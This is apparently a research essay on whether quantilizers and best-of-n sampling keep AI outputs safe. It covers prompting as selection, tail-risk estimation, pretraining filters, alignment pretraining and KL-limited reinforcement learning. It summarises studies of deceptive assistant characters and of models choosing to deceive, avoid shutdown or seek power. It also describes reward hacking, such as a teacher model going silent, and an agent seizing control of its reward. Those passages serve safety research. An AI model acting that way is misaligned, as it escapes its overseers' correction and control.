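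One commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems with no base distribution, such as an agent that learns from scratch to maximize a score, and were never meant to make generative models safer. Even that holds only if the training distribution is safe and the task does not require very strong selection. This is a fair account of Taylor's aim. But a developer who already has a language model can take a single sample, and any gain from selection comes with a higher upper bound on harm than that sample has. The commenter expected this statistical trade-off to matter much less than the possibility that the training distribution is unsafe.

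Another commenter suggested raising ability gradually. The developer would keep asking for the work of a pretty good biologist while training the model on its own outputs, so that the model's standard of "pretty good" drifts upward. Jermyn agreed that this might avoid a sudden jump to a deceptive AI, but thought a continuous path from the median human to a dangerous model was entirely plausible. The arithmetic supports his doubt, since expected harm can grow 20-fold per round, or 8,000-fold in three rounds, if each new model learns only from the top 5% of the previous model's outputs.

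The risk from the deceptive character depends on how common it is before selection. If it writes one in a billion of the outputs for a given prompt, best-of-100 returns its work at most one time in 10 million. That rate is believable for a prompt about a human biologist. But prompts now usually address the model as an AI assistant, and the web has many stories and essays about AIs that deceive people. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) speculates that a pretrained model might see either a genuinely aligned AI or a deceptively misaligned one as the natural continuation of the assistant character. Both would behave identically in later training, so that training could not correct a model that had settled on the deceptive one.

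### A prompt is a form of selection

Prompting for ability and sampling for ability look like separate dangers, but the same inequality governs both. Let P(y) be the probability that the model produces text y without any prompt, and let s be the total probability of the texts that fit some description, such as "written by an extremely capable engineer". A model that conditions perfectly on the description gives text y the probability

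P(y)/s if y fits the description, and 0 if it doesn't.

If a prompt conditions the model on a description that a fraction s of texts fit, it applies the quantilizer's rule with the description in place of the score. No text becomes more than 1/s times as likely, so expected harm is at most 1/s times that of the unprompted distribution. Asking for a one-in-1,000 author therefore has the same bound on expected harm as choosing the best of 1,000 texts by ordinary authors. If a developer combines such a prompt with best-of-n sampling, the two factors multiply and the bound becomes n/s.

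Suppose that one script in 100,000 is destructive and that exceptionally able engineers wrote one script in 1,000. If they wrote all the destructive ones, as many as one in 100 of their scripts could be destructive. Choosing the best of 100 samples from their scripts then raises the upper bound on the chance of choosing a destructive one to 100%. This is the worst case, and able engineers may well write safer scripts than other people do. A request for a careful engineer presumably lowers the harm. If we divide all texts among a set of descriptions and weight each description by its probability, the average harm equals the average harm without a prompt, so if one description raises the harm, others must lower it.

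For real prompts, the factor 1/s is too large to be useful. If the model gives each word a probability of about a tenth, a 50-word prompt has a probability of about one in 10^50, so harm could in principle rise by a factor of 10^50. We can therefore infer almost nothing about the outputs for one prompt from knowing that web text is harmless on average. A company that wants to use Taylor's bound has to measure the rate of harm for its own prompt.

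### Estimating how often rare harms occur

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured such rates for five open models with safety training. The researchers gave each model 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, and a judge model scored the answers. The table shows the share of requests that led to a harmful answer when the model always chose the most likely next word, and when the researchers drew 10,000 random samples per request.

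| Model | Harmful in the single most-likely-word answer | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

So a model that almost always refuses may still give some probability to a harmful answer on most requests.

Drawing 10,000 samples for every request is expensive, and it still misses anything much rarer than one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues therefore used importance sampling. They built an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, which makes harmful answers much more common. Let P(y) be the probability of answer y under the original model and U(y) its probability under the unsafe version, and let h(y) be 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The rate of harm under the original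 model is

Σ P(y)·h(y) = Σ U(y) · [P(y)/U(y)] · h(y).

The right-hand side averages over samples from the unsafe version, counting each harmful answer as P(y)/U(y) of a case. If the unsafe version gives a harmful answer one time in ten, and each of these answers is 1,000 times less likely under the original model, the estimated rate is one in 10,000. With this method, 500 samples were enough to measure rates of about that size, whereas 500 samples from the original model would usually contain no harmful answers.

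The estimates were very sensitive to wording. The researchers had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Qwen2.5-7B gave a harmful answer at an estimated rate of 2 in 10,000. The rate was 45% for the most harmful of the 25 rewrites, which asked how such beliefs can be "most potently spread".

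For the original wording, the n-fold bound gives a meaningful guarantee, limiting the harm rate of best-of-100 to 2%. For the rewrite, the bound exceeds 100% at three samples, and if the score favors harmful answers, best-of-5 would return one 95% of the time. Rewording the request multiplied the harm rate by 2,250, while best-of-2,000 can multiply it by at most 2,000. This example is extreme because it compares one request with the worst of 25 rewrites. But a deployed system also receives many wordings of the same request, so a rate measured for one wording is a poor basis for a guarantee about the others.

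Importance sampling can find only the kinds of harm that the unsafe version of the model produces. In the tests on harmful requests, Angell and colleagues steered the models away from refusing, which brings out answers that a model would normally withhold. A script that quietly deletes the wrong folder has little to do with refusal, so the unsafe version might produce such scripts no more often than the original does. If it produced them less often, the estimate would usually come out too low.

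Measuring harm also requires a way to recognize it. In Taylor's bound, harm is whatever the score leaves out, and a company that could recognize all of it would add it to the score. Measurement still makes sense when a thorough test is too slow for daily use. The company might check each new script for a second in production but spend an hour on each of 1,000 sampled scripts, restoring a copy of the server and comparing every file.

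Importance sampling gives an estimate, which can be wrong in either direction. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) compute a provable lower bound on the true rate of harm for a given prompt. They treat the possible answers as a tree that branches at every token, the word or word fragment that the model adds at each step. Their program explores the branches that look most likely to turn harmful and adds the exact probability of each harmful answer it finds to a running total. The true rate also includes any harmful answers the program hasn't found, so the total is a valid lower bound whenever the search stops.

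In one test, Llama-3.2-3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and an answer counted as harmful if it named certain chemicals. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers, while the tree search proved that the model produces them at a rate of at least 4.25 in 10 million. For a similar request to Phi-4, the proven rate was at least 2 in 100 trillion.

A lower bound of this kind can refute a claim of safety but cannot establish one, because the true rate may be far above the bound. For example, it would disprove a developer's claim that Llama gives such an answer at most once in 100 million times. To prove that the rate is at most one in 100,000, the search would have to find harmless answers whose probabilities add up to at least 99.999%, which is infeasible for long texts because each has a minuscule probability. A guarantee for best-of-n multiplies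 the base rate by n, so it needs an upper bound on that rate rather than a lower bound.

For the upper side, Nazeri and colleagues use ordinary samples and the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard way to infer a range for an unknown rate from a count. With no harmful answers among N samples, the upper end of the 95% interval is

1 − 0.025^(1/N), or roughly 3.7/N when N is large.

For Llama it was 5.2%, which by this formula corresponds to only about 70 complete answers. Together, the two methods establish only that the rate is between 4 in 10 million and 1 in 20. The upper bound for best-of-100 could therefore be anything from 1 in 24,000 to certainty.

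### From tested prompts to untested ones

A deployed system receives far more prompts than anyone can test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use a small set of prompts to predict how bad the worst prompt in a large set would be. For each prompt in the small set, they measured the probability that the model produces a certain harmful output. They then took the ten highest probabilities and transformed each probability p into −log(−log p). On this scale, the expected highest value tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so they fitted a line to the ten values and extended it to the larger set.

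They tested this on requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the pretrained base models of both. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Any error in the forecast makes the ceiling for best-of-n wrong by the same factor. If a company forecasts a harm rate of one in 100,000 for its worst prompt, the true rate may be one in 2,000.

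Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence, because a model can calculate that in a single pass. This leaves out all the other ways to give the same information, which importance sampling can account for. They also assumed that prompts in deployment come from the same source as the tested ones. This assumption fails when users look for weaknesses, or when a company starts using its script-writing model for a new kind of server.

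### Changing the text that the model learns from

If the base distribution is not safe enough, the most direct way to try to improve it is to remove harmful documents before pretraining. The classifier that Mendu and colleagues built to do this catches 81% of toxic pages. If 2.1–4.1% of a corpus is toxic, the toxic pages it misses would make up about 0.4–0.8% of the corpus. Filtering therefore lowers the rate by about a factor of five, and choosing the best of five samples can undo that reduction.

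*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) went well beyond filtering by using a language model to rewrite harmful web pages as educational material, adding dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests, and marking unsafe passages with a special tag so that the finished model could steer away from them. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. This is a large gain by the standards of the field, but at 8.4% the n-fold bound passes 100% with 12 samples.

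Filtering works best against outputs that depend on rare knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents on dangerous biology from the pretraining corpus and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the corpus. The models lacked the knowledge and did not readily regain it, even after 10,000 steps of further training on the removed subject, but they could still use the information if it appeared in the prompt.

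By contrast, filtering seems insufficient against general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with a harmful request. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a tendency does not require precise knowledge, whereas a scientific fact comes from a few documents that a filter can find. A destructive maintenance script needs only everyday commands, so no filter could stop a model from writing one by withholding knowledge.

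Other researchers add text about well-behaved AIs. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training text about AI. They then gave each model situations in which an AI assistant could deceive people, avoid a shutdown or seek power, and had it choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. The model trained on an ordinary corpus chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most text about AI lowered this to 31%. Adding stories of misaligned AIs, at about 1% of the training text, raised it to 51%, and adding the same amount of text about aligned AIs lowered it to 9%. On questions from a textbook that the researchers had kept out of the added text, the aligned stories lowered the rate from 40% to 6%.

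These numbers bear on Jermyn's worry about deceptive characters. When a prompt casts a pretrained model as an AI assistant in a tempting situation, the misaligned AI can account for nearly half the probability, so it can turn up in far fewer than a million draws. The test exaggerates the danger somewhat, because it offers the misaligned action as one of two options, and a model writing freely might seldom produce it. But even the best model's 9% would be far too high for a base distribution.

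How far the improvement extends is uncertain. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) compared several ways of building a desired assistant character into pretraining and found that the models scored similarly on tests of values and AI risk until after post-training, the later stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The results may differ because Tice and colleagues wrote their added documents around the same scenarios that appear in the main test.

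OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the documents from Tice and colleagues on a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The documents had the expected effect on the original multiple-choice questions, but it was smaller and tended to fade during reasoning training. In more realistic tests, where the model chatted or worked as an agent, stories about aligned AIs had no consistent advantage over stories about misaligned ones. A company that samples scripts from an agent therefore can't count on the drop from 45% to 9%.

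### When the base distribution is already a product of optimization

Most samples today come from post-trained models, which developers have fine-tuned on example conversations and then trained with reinforcement learning to produce higher-scoring answers, often as judged by a reward model. Best-of-n sampling from such a model still raises expected harm at most n-fold, but that is relative to the post-trained model's own expected harm. To compare the result with human writing, we also need r, the largest ratio by which post-training raised the probability of any output. Expected harm can then reach n·r times the human level, and usual training methods put no useful limit on r.

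Suppose a pretrained model writes a destructive script once in 100,000 times, and a reward model scores these scripts 10, because they free so much disk space, and all others 0. In the ideal case, training for a high score with a penalty on KL divergence produces the tilted distribution, whose temperature is the weight of the penalty. At a temperature of 1, the probability of a destructive script is multiplied by about 22,000 before rescaling, and these scripts make up 18% of the trained model's output. The KL divergence from the pretrained model is only 1.6 nats, less than half that of best-of-100. Best-of-10 with the same reward model then returns a destructive script 86% of the time, compared with once in 10,000 times when applied directly to the pretrained model.

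Post-training can also make a model far safer than human text. In the study by Angell and colleagues, Phi-4 gave a harmful answer to one of the requests at an estimated rate of 5 in a trillion, which no sample of web pages could match. When developers look for a harm and train against it, a post-trained model may be the better base. But training does not discourage harms that the reward model overlooks, and may encourage them, as in the script example. If a developer then uses the same reward model to choose among samples, that selection favors the same mistakes again.

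Post-trained models also resemble people less. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of hundreds of psychological experiments, with about 208,000 participants, to measure how much probability each model gave to what the participants did. Post-trained models predicted people worse than their own base models in almost every comparison. The average effects were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-following models and 0.14 for reasoning models. In the Qwen family, though, the gap for instruction-following models grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5. The result weakens any argument that a model's outputs are harmless because they are what people would do, although predicting choices in an experiment is not the same as being safe.

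Good behavior from pretraining may not survive later training either. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter that puts fairness above profit in dispatching trading ships. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the most profitable. When fairness and profit conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. After they replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favored profit, it followed the charter 13% of the time.

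In conversation, the two versions of the model were nearly indistinguishable, since both could recall the charter and endorsed it at about the same rate. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, a model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and then picked the profitable ship anyway. A model's answers to questions about its values are therefore weak evidence about whether its base distribution is safe to act on, so a developer has to measure what the model does in the task itself.

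Post-training can also make a model behave more like people. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on the results of psychological experiments, and it predicted human behavior better than its base model even on tasks it had not seen, by 0.28 standard deviations. A company could similarly fine-tune a model on scripts by its own administrators, whose accident record it can look up. The trusted distribution would then come from known people, and the base distribution would be safe to the extent that the model behaves as they do.

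## The gap between a model and the people it imitates

Suppose none of the administrators whose scripts the company uses for fine-tuning has ever destroyed any data. Best-of-n sampling still draws from the model, which has only learned to predict what they write. Even a very good predictor can assign a small probability to scripts that none of them would write.

### What prediction training penalizes

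Let τ(y) be the probability that the administrators produce script y, and β(y) the model's probability. Training a model to predict their scripts amounts to minimizing

KL(τ‖β) = Σ τ(y) · log(τ(y)/β(y)).

This KL divergence averages over what people write, while the KL figures for best-of-n average over what the selected outputs contain. If people sometimes write y and the model gives it almost no probability, the logarithm is very large. If people never write y, its term is zero whatever probability the model gives it. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a "zero penalty", which is true of that single term. The divergence still penalizes the model indirectly, because any probability it gives to y is unavailable for other outputs.

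If the model gives a probability of one in 10,000 to a script that the administrators never write, the divergence rises by only 0.0001 nats. It rises about ten times as much if the model gives one in a billion to a script that they write once in 10,000 times, and becomes infinite if the model gives such a script no probability at all. When the training data leave it unclear whether people would ever write something, it is therefore safer for a predictor to give it some probability. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) points out that a model could avoid this hedging only by identifying exactly which words never occur in a given context, and language is too complex for that.

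Finding where the misplaced probability goes requires knowing the true distribution, which nobody knows for human text. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) instead used one language model as the source and trained others on its output. The new models gave too little probability to the source's sentences, especially the rare ones, and too much to sentences garbled by swapping, deleting, inserting and replacing words. More training data helped at first, but the error leveled off well before 30 million sentences. The models were of the GPT-2 generation, and the study tested garbled sentences rather than dangerous ones, but the misplaced probability did go to sentences the source would hardly ever produce.

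Larger models have not made the problem disappear. A perfect imitator's own text would be exactly as unpredictable to it, on average, as human text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) tested this in pretrained models with up to about 70 billion parameters. The models' own text became less and less predictable as it went on, while human text did not. The paper's explanation is that a model sometimes produces a rare token, has to continue from it, and drifts further from its training data. For ordinary prose, larger models drifted almost as much as small ones. At the rates the paper's theory predicts, reducing the drift tenfold would take 10 billion times as much data for stories and about 1,000 times as much for code.

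Developers usually deal with the drift by truncation, which means forbidding very improbable tokens. This removes much of the nonsense but does little to prevent a destructive script, which can consist entirely of common commands and an ordinary folder name.

Some errors are unavoidable even if every training example is correct. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved a lower limit on how often a pretrained model produces false statements, based on how hard it is to tell valid statements from invalid ones. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that always answers "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would predict text very poorly. The location of a company's audit records, like a birthday, can't be inferred from a pattern.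 The administrators know the right folder, but a model that has seen its name only once may delete the wrong one.

### One in 10,000 instead of never

Suppose the administrators never write a script that empties the archive folder, and the model writes one once in 10,000 times. Emptying the archive frees more space than anything else, so the automatic check gives these scripts the highest scores. Best-of-n sampling then returns one whenever it draws one:

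| Number of samples | Chance of emptying the archive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |

Taylor's bound is correct here relative to the model. Best-of-1,000 can raise the rate of harm to at most 10%, and it gets close. But anyone who had applied the formula to the administrators' own record, where the rate is zero, would have multiplied 1,000 by zero and expected no harm.

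Good prediction does limit the damage, although the limit is too weak to be of much use. Let u be the model's total probability for the scripts that people never write. The people put all their probability on the remaining scripts and the model puts only 1 − u there, so the divergence KL(τ‖β) is at least −log(1 − u). Turned around,

u ≤ 1 − e^(−KL(τ‖β)).

For small divergences, the right-hand side is roughly equal to the divergence. To keep the chance of such a script to 1% with best-of-100, the model would have to be within 0.0001 nats of the administrators over a whole script. A model that is off by 0.01 nats per token is off by 2 nats after 200 tokens, and by the formula, u could then be as high as 86%. The divergence is also hard to measure, because a model's prediction loss includes both the divergence and the natural unpredictability of what people write.

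Testing 30,000 drafts in a sandbox would have a 95% chance of revealing the problem, which the administrators' record could never reveal. Testing works less well when the dangerous behavior appears only in situations that have not come up yet, and there is a theoretical argument that a good predictor can behave this way.

### Two small divergences do not add up

The argument comes from *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024), which studies reinforcement learning with a limit on KL divergence from a base model. Training the base model β to predict what people write brings it close to the people's distribution τ, making KL(τ‖β) small. The limit then keeps the trained policy π close to the base model by keeping KL(π‖β) small. Even when both divergences are small, the policy's divergence from the people, KL(π‖τ), can be large.

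For ordinary distances, this would follow from the triangle inequality, under which the direct route between two points is never longer than a detour through a third. KL divergence does not satisfy this inequality, as the archive example shows. In that example, KL(τ‖β) is 0.0001. If the policy is the unmodified model, KL(π‖β) is zero, but KL(π‖τ) is infinite because the policy sometimes does what the people never do.

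Prediction training does not limit how many times more likely an output can be from the model than from the people it imitates. In the archive example, that ratio is infinite. Density ratios still multiply, as they did for post-trained models, but without a limit on this one, multiplying them gives no useful bound.

Another measure of distance would not necessarily do better than KL. Cohen and colleagues show that a limit on total variation distance would be worse, because only the actions with the highest expected score gain probability under it, even when the base model imitates people perfectly. Under a KL limit or best-of-n, actions that are impossible for the base model at least stay impossible.

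### Waiting for something new to happen

Their main theorem concerns an idealized predictor that treats every possible computer program as a candidate explanation of how people behave. A program that is L bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−L), so simpler explanations count for more. As data about people's actions come in, weight shifts toward the programs that predicted those actions well. This method is called Solomonoff induction. No real computer can carry it out, but theorists use it as a model of ideal reasoning from data.

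Now let an agent optimize some score while staying close to this predictor, and let E be an event that has never happened before. The theorem says that once E occurs, there is a policy with a nearly maximal score whose KL divergence from the predictor, over the agent's entire remaining life, is small. The proof runs as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts the people. Write a second program that makes the same predictions until E happens and from then on acts to maximize the score.
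2. The second program is longer by some number of bits, Δ. The extra code has to describe the score, the event and a target for how high a score to reach, and it needs a general search procedure.
3. Its initial weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the first program.
4. Since E has never happened, both programs have made identical predictions. No amount of data on the people's behavior has shifted weight from one to the other.
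5. The same construction works for every program in the mixture. When E happens, at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the predictor's total weight is on programs that now maximize the score.

A policy that maximizes the score from that moment on therefore never gives a course of action more than 2^Δ times the probability the predictor gives it, so its KL divergence is at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats. (The printed theorem divides by log 2 where the proof supports multiplying, so it states a looser limit.) If Δ were 20, the maximizing share would be about one in a million and the divergence at most 14 nats. This divergence comes only from the switch to maximizing, and the agent can then behave in an entirely inhuman way without adding to it. The agent can also imitate people while it waits for a suitable event, which adds no divergence.

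The proof holds even if the people would never do what the maximizer does, because the predictor has no data on them in the new situation and can't rule it out. Cohen and colleagues think a nearly maximal score is dangerous because a capable agent in the real world may only be able to get one by seizing control of whatever determines its reward.

In the theorem, more data on the people helps only by making unprecedented events harder to describe, since the simple ones happen early and are then no longer unprecedented. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the simplest new thing that happened to you last month with the simplest new thing in your second month of life. But they prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. This is because reaching a certain time is itself an event, and some enormous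 times have very short descriptions. For example, "step number ten to the power of 100" is a short description of an event that stays in the future for a very long time.

This part of the argument is weaker than it sounds, because the proof allows the simple event to be unimaginably far in the future. It therefore doesn't show that a system in use for ten years will encounter one. Practical experience is better evidence. Cohen and colleagues note that developers of self-driving cars have enormous datasets and still run into road conditions that nobody recorded. Servers also encounter new situations, such as the first full disk on a leap day or the first job after a merger, and a test suite covers these only if somebody thinks of them.

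### The teacher who says nothing

To test whether something similar happens in a real model, Cohen and colleagues set up a conversation between a teacher and a student. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model in its pretrained form, wrote the student's replies and was also the base model for the teacher. A small classifier rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and these ratings were the teacher's reward. The researchers then trained the teacher with reinforcement learning, under a hard limit on its total KL divergence from Mixtral over a 256-token conversation. The limit was 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

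With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies too, and each one scored 0.5 because the classifier rates an empty reply as neutral. Empty turns are short, so many fit into one conversation, and the teacher also learned to switch from double to single line spacing to fit in more. With 10 nats, the teacher went silent less reliably, but it still used nearly all of its budget to make silence more likely.

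Most of the divergence came from the first few empty turns. Once a transcript contains several, Mixtral itself predicts more, so further empty turns add almost no divergence. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation and kept the total divergence budget the same, the share of empty turns stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20, although the divergence per token had halved. They conclude that developers should watch total divergence instead of divergence per token.

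GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts, and usually preferred the teacher that had undergone less optimization.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat teacher | Base, 84.7% | Base, 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat teacher | Base, 88.7% | Base, 96.0% |
| 10-nat teacher against 20-nat teacher | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

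The experiment shows that a moderate KL budget can allow a complete change of behavior if the new behavior is simple. It is less clear that the gap between Mixtral and human writers caused this change. Cohen and colleagues argue that 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and that surely fewer than one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who answers a shy student with repeated silence. This is plausible, but it is a guess about the training data. Web pages contain many empty templates and broken transcripts, and Mixtral may have predicted them accurately. An experiment with a known source, like the one by LeBrun and colleagues, could distinguish between the two explanations.

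The link to the theorem is also partial, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. In the theorem, the maximizing behavior is simple because "maximize the score" is a short instruction. Silence is simple for other reasons and happens to score well. Mixtral is also not an ideal reasoner that considers every program, and a real network may never learn anything like "imitate people until E, then maximize". They reply that Solomonoff induction represents extremely careful and open-minded prediction, so a flaw in it should worry anyone whose models are getting better at prediction. The conference version of the paper (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) still describes current systems as too weak to show the predicted failure in full. Models have since become far more capable than Mixtral, so that weakness is less reassuring than it was.

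### How much of this can best-of-n reach?

Cohen and colleagues tested reinforcement learning, not sampling, so applying their result to best-of-n is an inference. A policy that makes up a share 2^(−Δ) of what the predictor might do takes about 2^Δ draws to find. By the KL formula for best-of-n, a budget of 10 nats corresponds to choosing the best of roughly 60,000 samples, and 20 nats to the best of 1.3 billion. Best-of-300 corresponds to 4.7 nats.

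A single choice among a few hundred samples can therefore amplify rare behavior much less. A budget of 10 nats can make a behavior certain even if it makes up only one in 22,000 of the model's outputs, but best-of-300 returns that behavior at most 1.4% of the time. For the share that corresponds to 20 nats, the chance is below one in a million. A system can build up to such budgets by selecting again at every step, but not by choosing once among complete scripts.

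The theorem gives only a lower bound on the dangerous share, 2^(−Δ). The true share could be much larger, as it is for the archive scripts, at one in 10,000. The sampling limit is reassuring only for behavior that is as rare in the model as the lower bound.

If no one selects among a model's samples, a tiny share of bad behavior hardly matters. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced model that only imitates people would very likely not cause human extinction. They reason that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a model that did so would be a very poor imitation and easy to distinguish from a person. They reject six opposing arguments, including one from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He argues that a predictor must give substantial weight to the hypothesis that an alien intelligence is producing its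 data and will insert a harmful "mistake" at a well-chosen moment. Cohen and Hutter accept that this hypothesis is coherent but think it is too complicated to receive much weight.

Their view is consistent with the 2024 theorem, although the two papers can look contradictory. A hypothesis with a weight of one in a million spoils only one sample in a million, but a strong optimizer can seek out that case and act on it every time. Best-of-n falls between single sampling and strong optimization, and moves closer to strong optimization as n grows.

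### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the base model with one that never gives an action more probability than the people do. The design comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator what to do.

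Suppose three models of an administrator remain plausible:

| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete old logs | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Compress files | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Empty the archive | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask the administrator | – | – | – | 0.10 |

An average of the three models would empty the archive about one time in 300. The pessimistic imitator never empties it, because two of the models give that action zero probability. The imitator requests help 10% of the time.

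If the set includes the true description of the administrator, the lowest probability that any description in the set assigns to an action cannot exceed the administrator's probability of taking it. Any policy within b nats of the imitator is then also within b nats of the administrator, a guarantee that ordinary prediction does not provide. The same reasoning should work for best-of-n, though Cohen and colleagues do not discuss it. If each draw produces script y with probability at most τ(y), the best of n draws is y with probability at most n·τ(y). Taylor's bound would then hold relative to the people themselves.

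A parameter α sets how unlikely a model can be and still stay in the set. If the true description has initial weight w, it stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. If w is one in a million and α is one in 100 million, that probability is at least 99%. A smaller α is safer, but it keeps more models in the set. Their predictions then differ more often, so the imitator requests help more often.

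Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that requests for help become rare over time. In a toy example, the imitator considered about half a million candidate models of a human travel agent as it learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients. It asked for help about 490 times over roughly 12,000 recommendations, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. But if all the candidate models start with equal weight, the theorem's limit on the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is around 10^50 for this example, which is too large to explain the good result.

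In 2024, Cohen and colleagues had no practical version of their method to test with language models. The exact method searches a vast set of possible demonstrators, whereas standard training produces one model that averages over its uncertainty. An ensemble of separately trained models could stand in for the set, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might miss the same thing. The proof also assumes that one candidate in the set describes the demonstrator exactly, which no model of a real person does. Choosing α requires estimating that candidate's initial weight.

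Even a working version would limit what the system can do. One commenter on the LessWrong post *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* objected that the plan works only until you want an AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. Another thought that people can often judge results far outside their experience, such as a cure for malaria, even if the steps toward it look nothing like what they would have done. An imitator that stops to ask at every unfamiliar step would struggle with such a task. The objection matters little for maintenance scripts, since the company wants only scripts that a good administrator could write.

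Later work has made asking for help and abstaining more concrete. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, an agent in a world with irreversible mistakes can learn to perform well while asking for help in a shrinking fraction of its steps. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives an algorithm that only needs to sample from several models and compute the probability each assigns to an output. It draws an output from one of the models at random and tends to accept it only if enough of the others assign it about the same probability. After R failed attempts, it returns nothing. The probability of a harmful output is at most R times the average for the s safest models. The user chooses s, and nobody has to know which models are the safest.

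With three models and s = 2, the algorithm would never return an archive-emptying script that only one of the models can produce. Like the pessimistic imitator, it relies on the lowest probabilities, but its risk is compared with that of the safest models, not that of people. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little in the probabilities they give to particular texts, in which case the algorithm mostly returns nothing. Training all three models on the same administrators' scripts should increase the overlap, but it also makes all three more likely to learn the same wrong folder name.

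## How many samples to draw: capability gained against protection lost

Each extra draw raises the upper bound on expected harm by the same amount, but the win rate against a single sample, which is at most n/(n + 1), soon levels off. Going from 1 draw to 2 doubles the bound on harm and raises the maximum win rate from 50% to 67%. Going from 100 draws to 200 also doubles the bound, but raises the maximum win rate only from 99.0% to 99.5%.

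Drawing thousands of samples makes sense when only one in thousands succeeds. On a hard task nearly every sample fails, so an output can rank at the 99th percentile and still fail. If only the win rate mattered, there would be little reason to draw more than a few dozen samples.

Bits are a better measure of selection for such tasks. Picking one of n candidates takes log₂ n bits, so every doubling of n adds one bit. Best-of-100 adds at most 6.6 bits to what the model wrote, and best-of-10,000 adds at most 13.3.

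### Harm has to be rarer than success

Let s be the probability that a single draw solves the task, and suppose that a test recognizes solutions. When s is small, 1/s draws include at least one solution about 63% of the time, and 3/s draws about 95% of the time. A developer therefore needs about 1/s draws, or a few times as many to be fairly sure. If a single draw is harmful with probability p, the ceiling on harm at n = 1/s is

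n · p = p/s.

The guarantee is useful only if harm is much rarer than success. In the script example, one draft in 100,000 destroys data. If the model solves the task once in 100 attempts, the ceiling on the chance that the chosen draft destroys data is one in 1,000, but it rises to one in two if the model succeeds only once in 50,000 attempts.

With a pass-or-fail test, the ceiling stops rising at p/s. If the company picks at random among the drafts that pass, then as it draws more, the distribution of its pick approaches the model's distribution restricted to passing drafts, in which each passing draft is 1/s times as likely as before. With a graded score, such as the amount of disk space freed, the ceiling has no such limit, because more draws keep shifting the choice toward higher-scoring drafts.

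A better model can help more than a larger n. If training raises s from one in 1,000 to one in ten and leaves p unchanged, the company needs a hundredth as many draws, and the ceiling falls from 1% to 0.01%. But training may also raise p, so the company has to measure both.

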